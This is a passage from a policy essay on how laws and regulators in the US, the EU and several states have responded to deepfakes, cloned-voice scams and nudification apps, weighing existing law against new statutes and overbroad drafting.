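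The Council's 5% is an opinion about 2035, and nobody will be able to score it because there is no agreed test for "keeping up". Another result is easier to compare with events: more than 70% of the experts said a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. That matches the record for manipulation well. A regulator acted within eighteen days of calls to voters impersonating Biden, and the EU acted eleven months after the Grok scandal, while years of warnings without a scandal had produced little. Institutions can evidently move quickly, but they tend to let the lead time pass until someone is harmed.

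The main counterargument is that people already had more legal protection than a table of new laws suggests. Fraud law already applied to cloned voices, and defamation law to many faked videos. Strahler, for example, pleaded guilty to three offences. Two of them, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, came from laws older than deepfakes, so prosecutors could have charged him without the Take It Down Act.

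The argument applies only partly to sexual deepfakes. Before the Act, a woman whose classmate posted a single fake nude often had no federal crime to report, and she had no right to have the image removed within two days. Old laws mostly punish the person responsible, if anyone can find them, whereas the new ones are useful mainly because they place a duty on companies that can limit the damage. The FTC is moving in the same direction on scams. In September 2026 it asked for comments on extending its rule against impersonation to address how platforms' advertising systems may help scammers.

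Legislating quickly has its own risks, as Texas found with its definition of a deepfake. Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" technology, which xAI sued to block, may be another example. Masnick (2026), who has no sympathy for such apps or for xAI, called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thought it clearly unconstitutional. The EU's ban on the same technology is narrower. It leaves companies free to develop image generators, excludes cartoons, and applies to general-purpose systems only if abuse is foreseeable and the systems lack reasonable safeguards. Narrower drafting does not necessarily delay a law, since legislators agreed on the EU's ban within the same eleven months.
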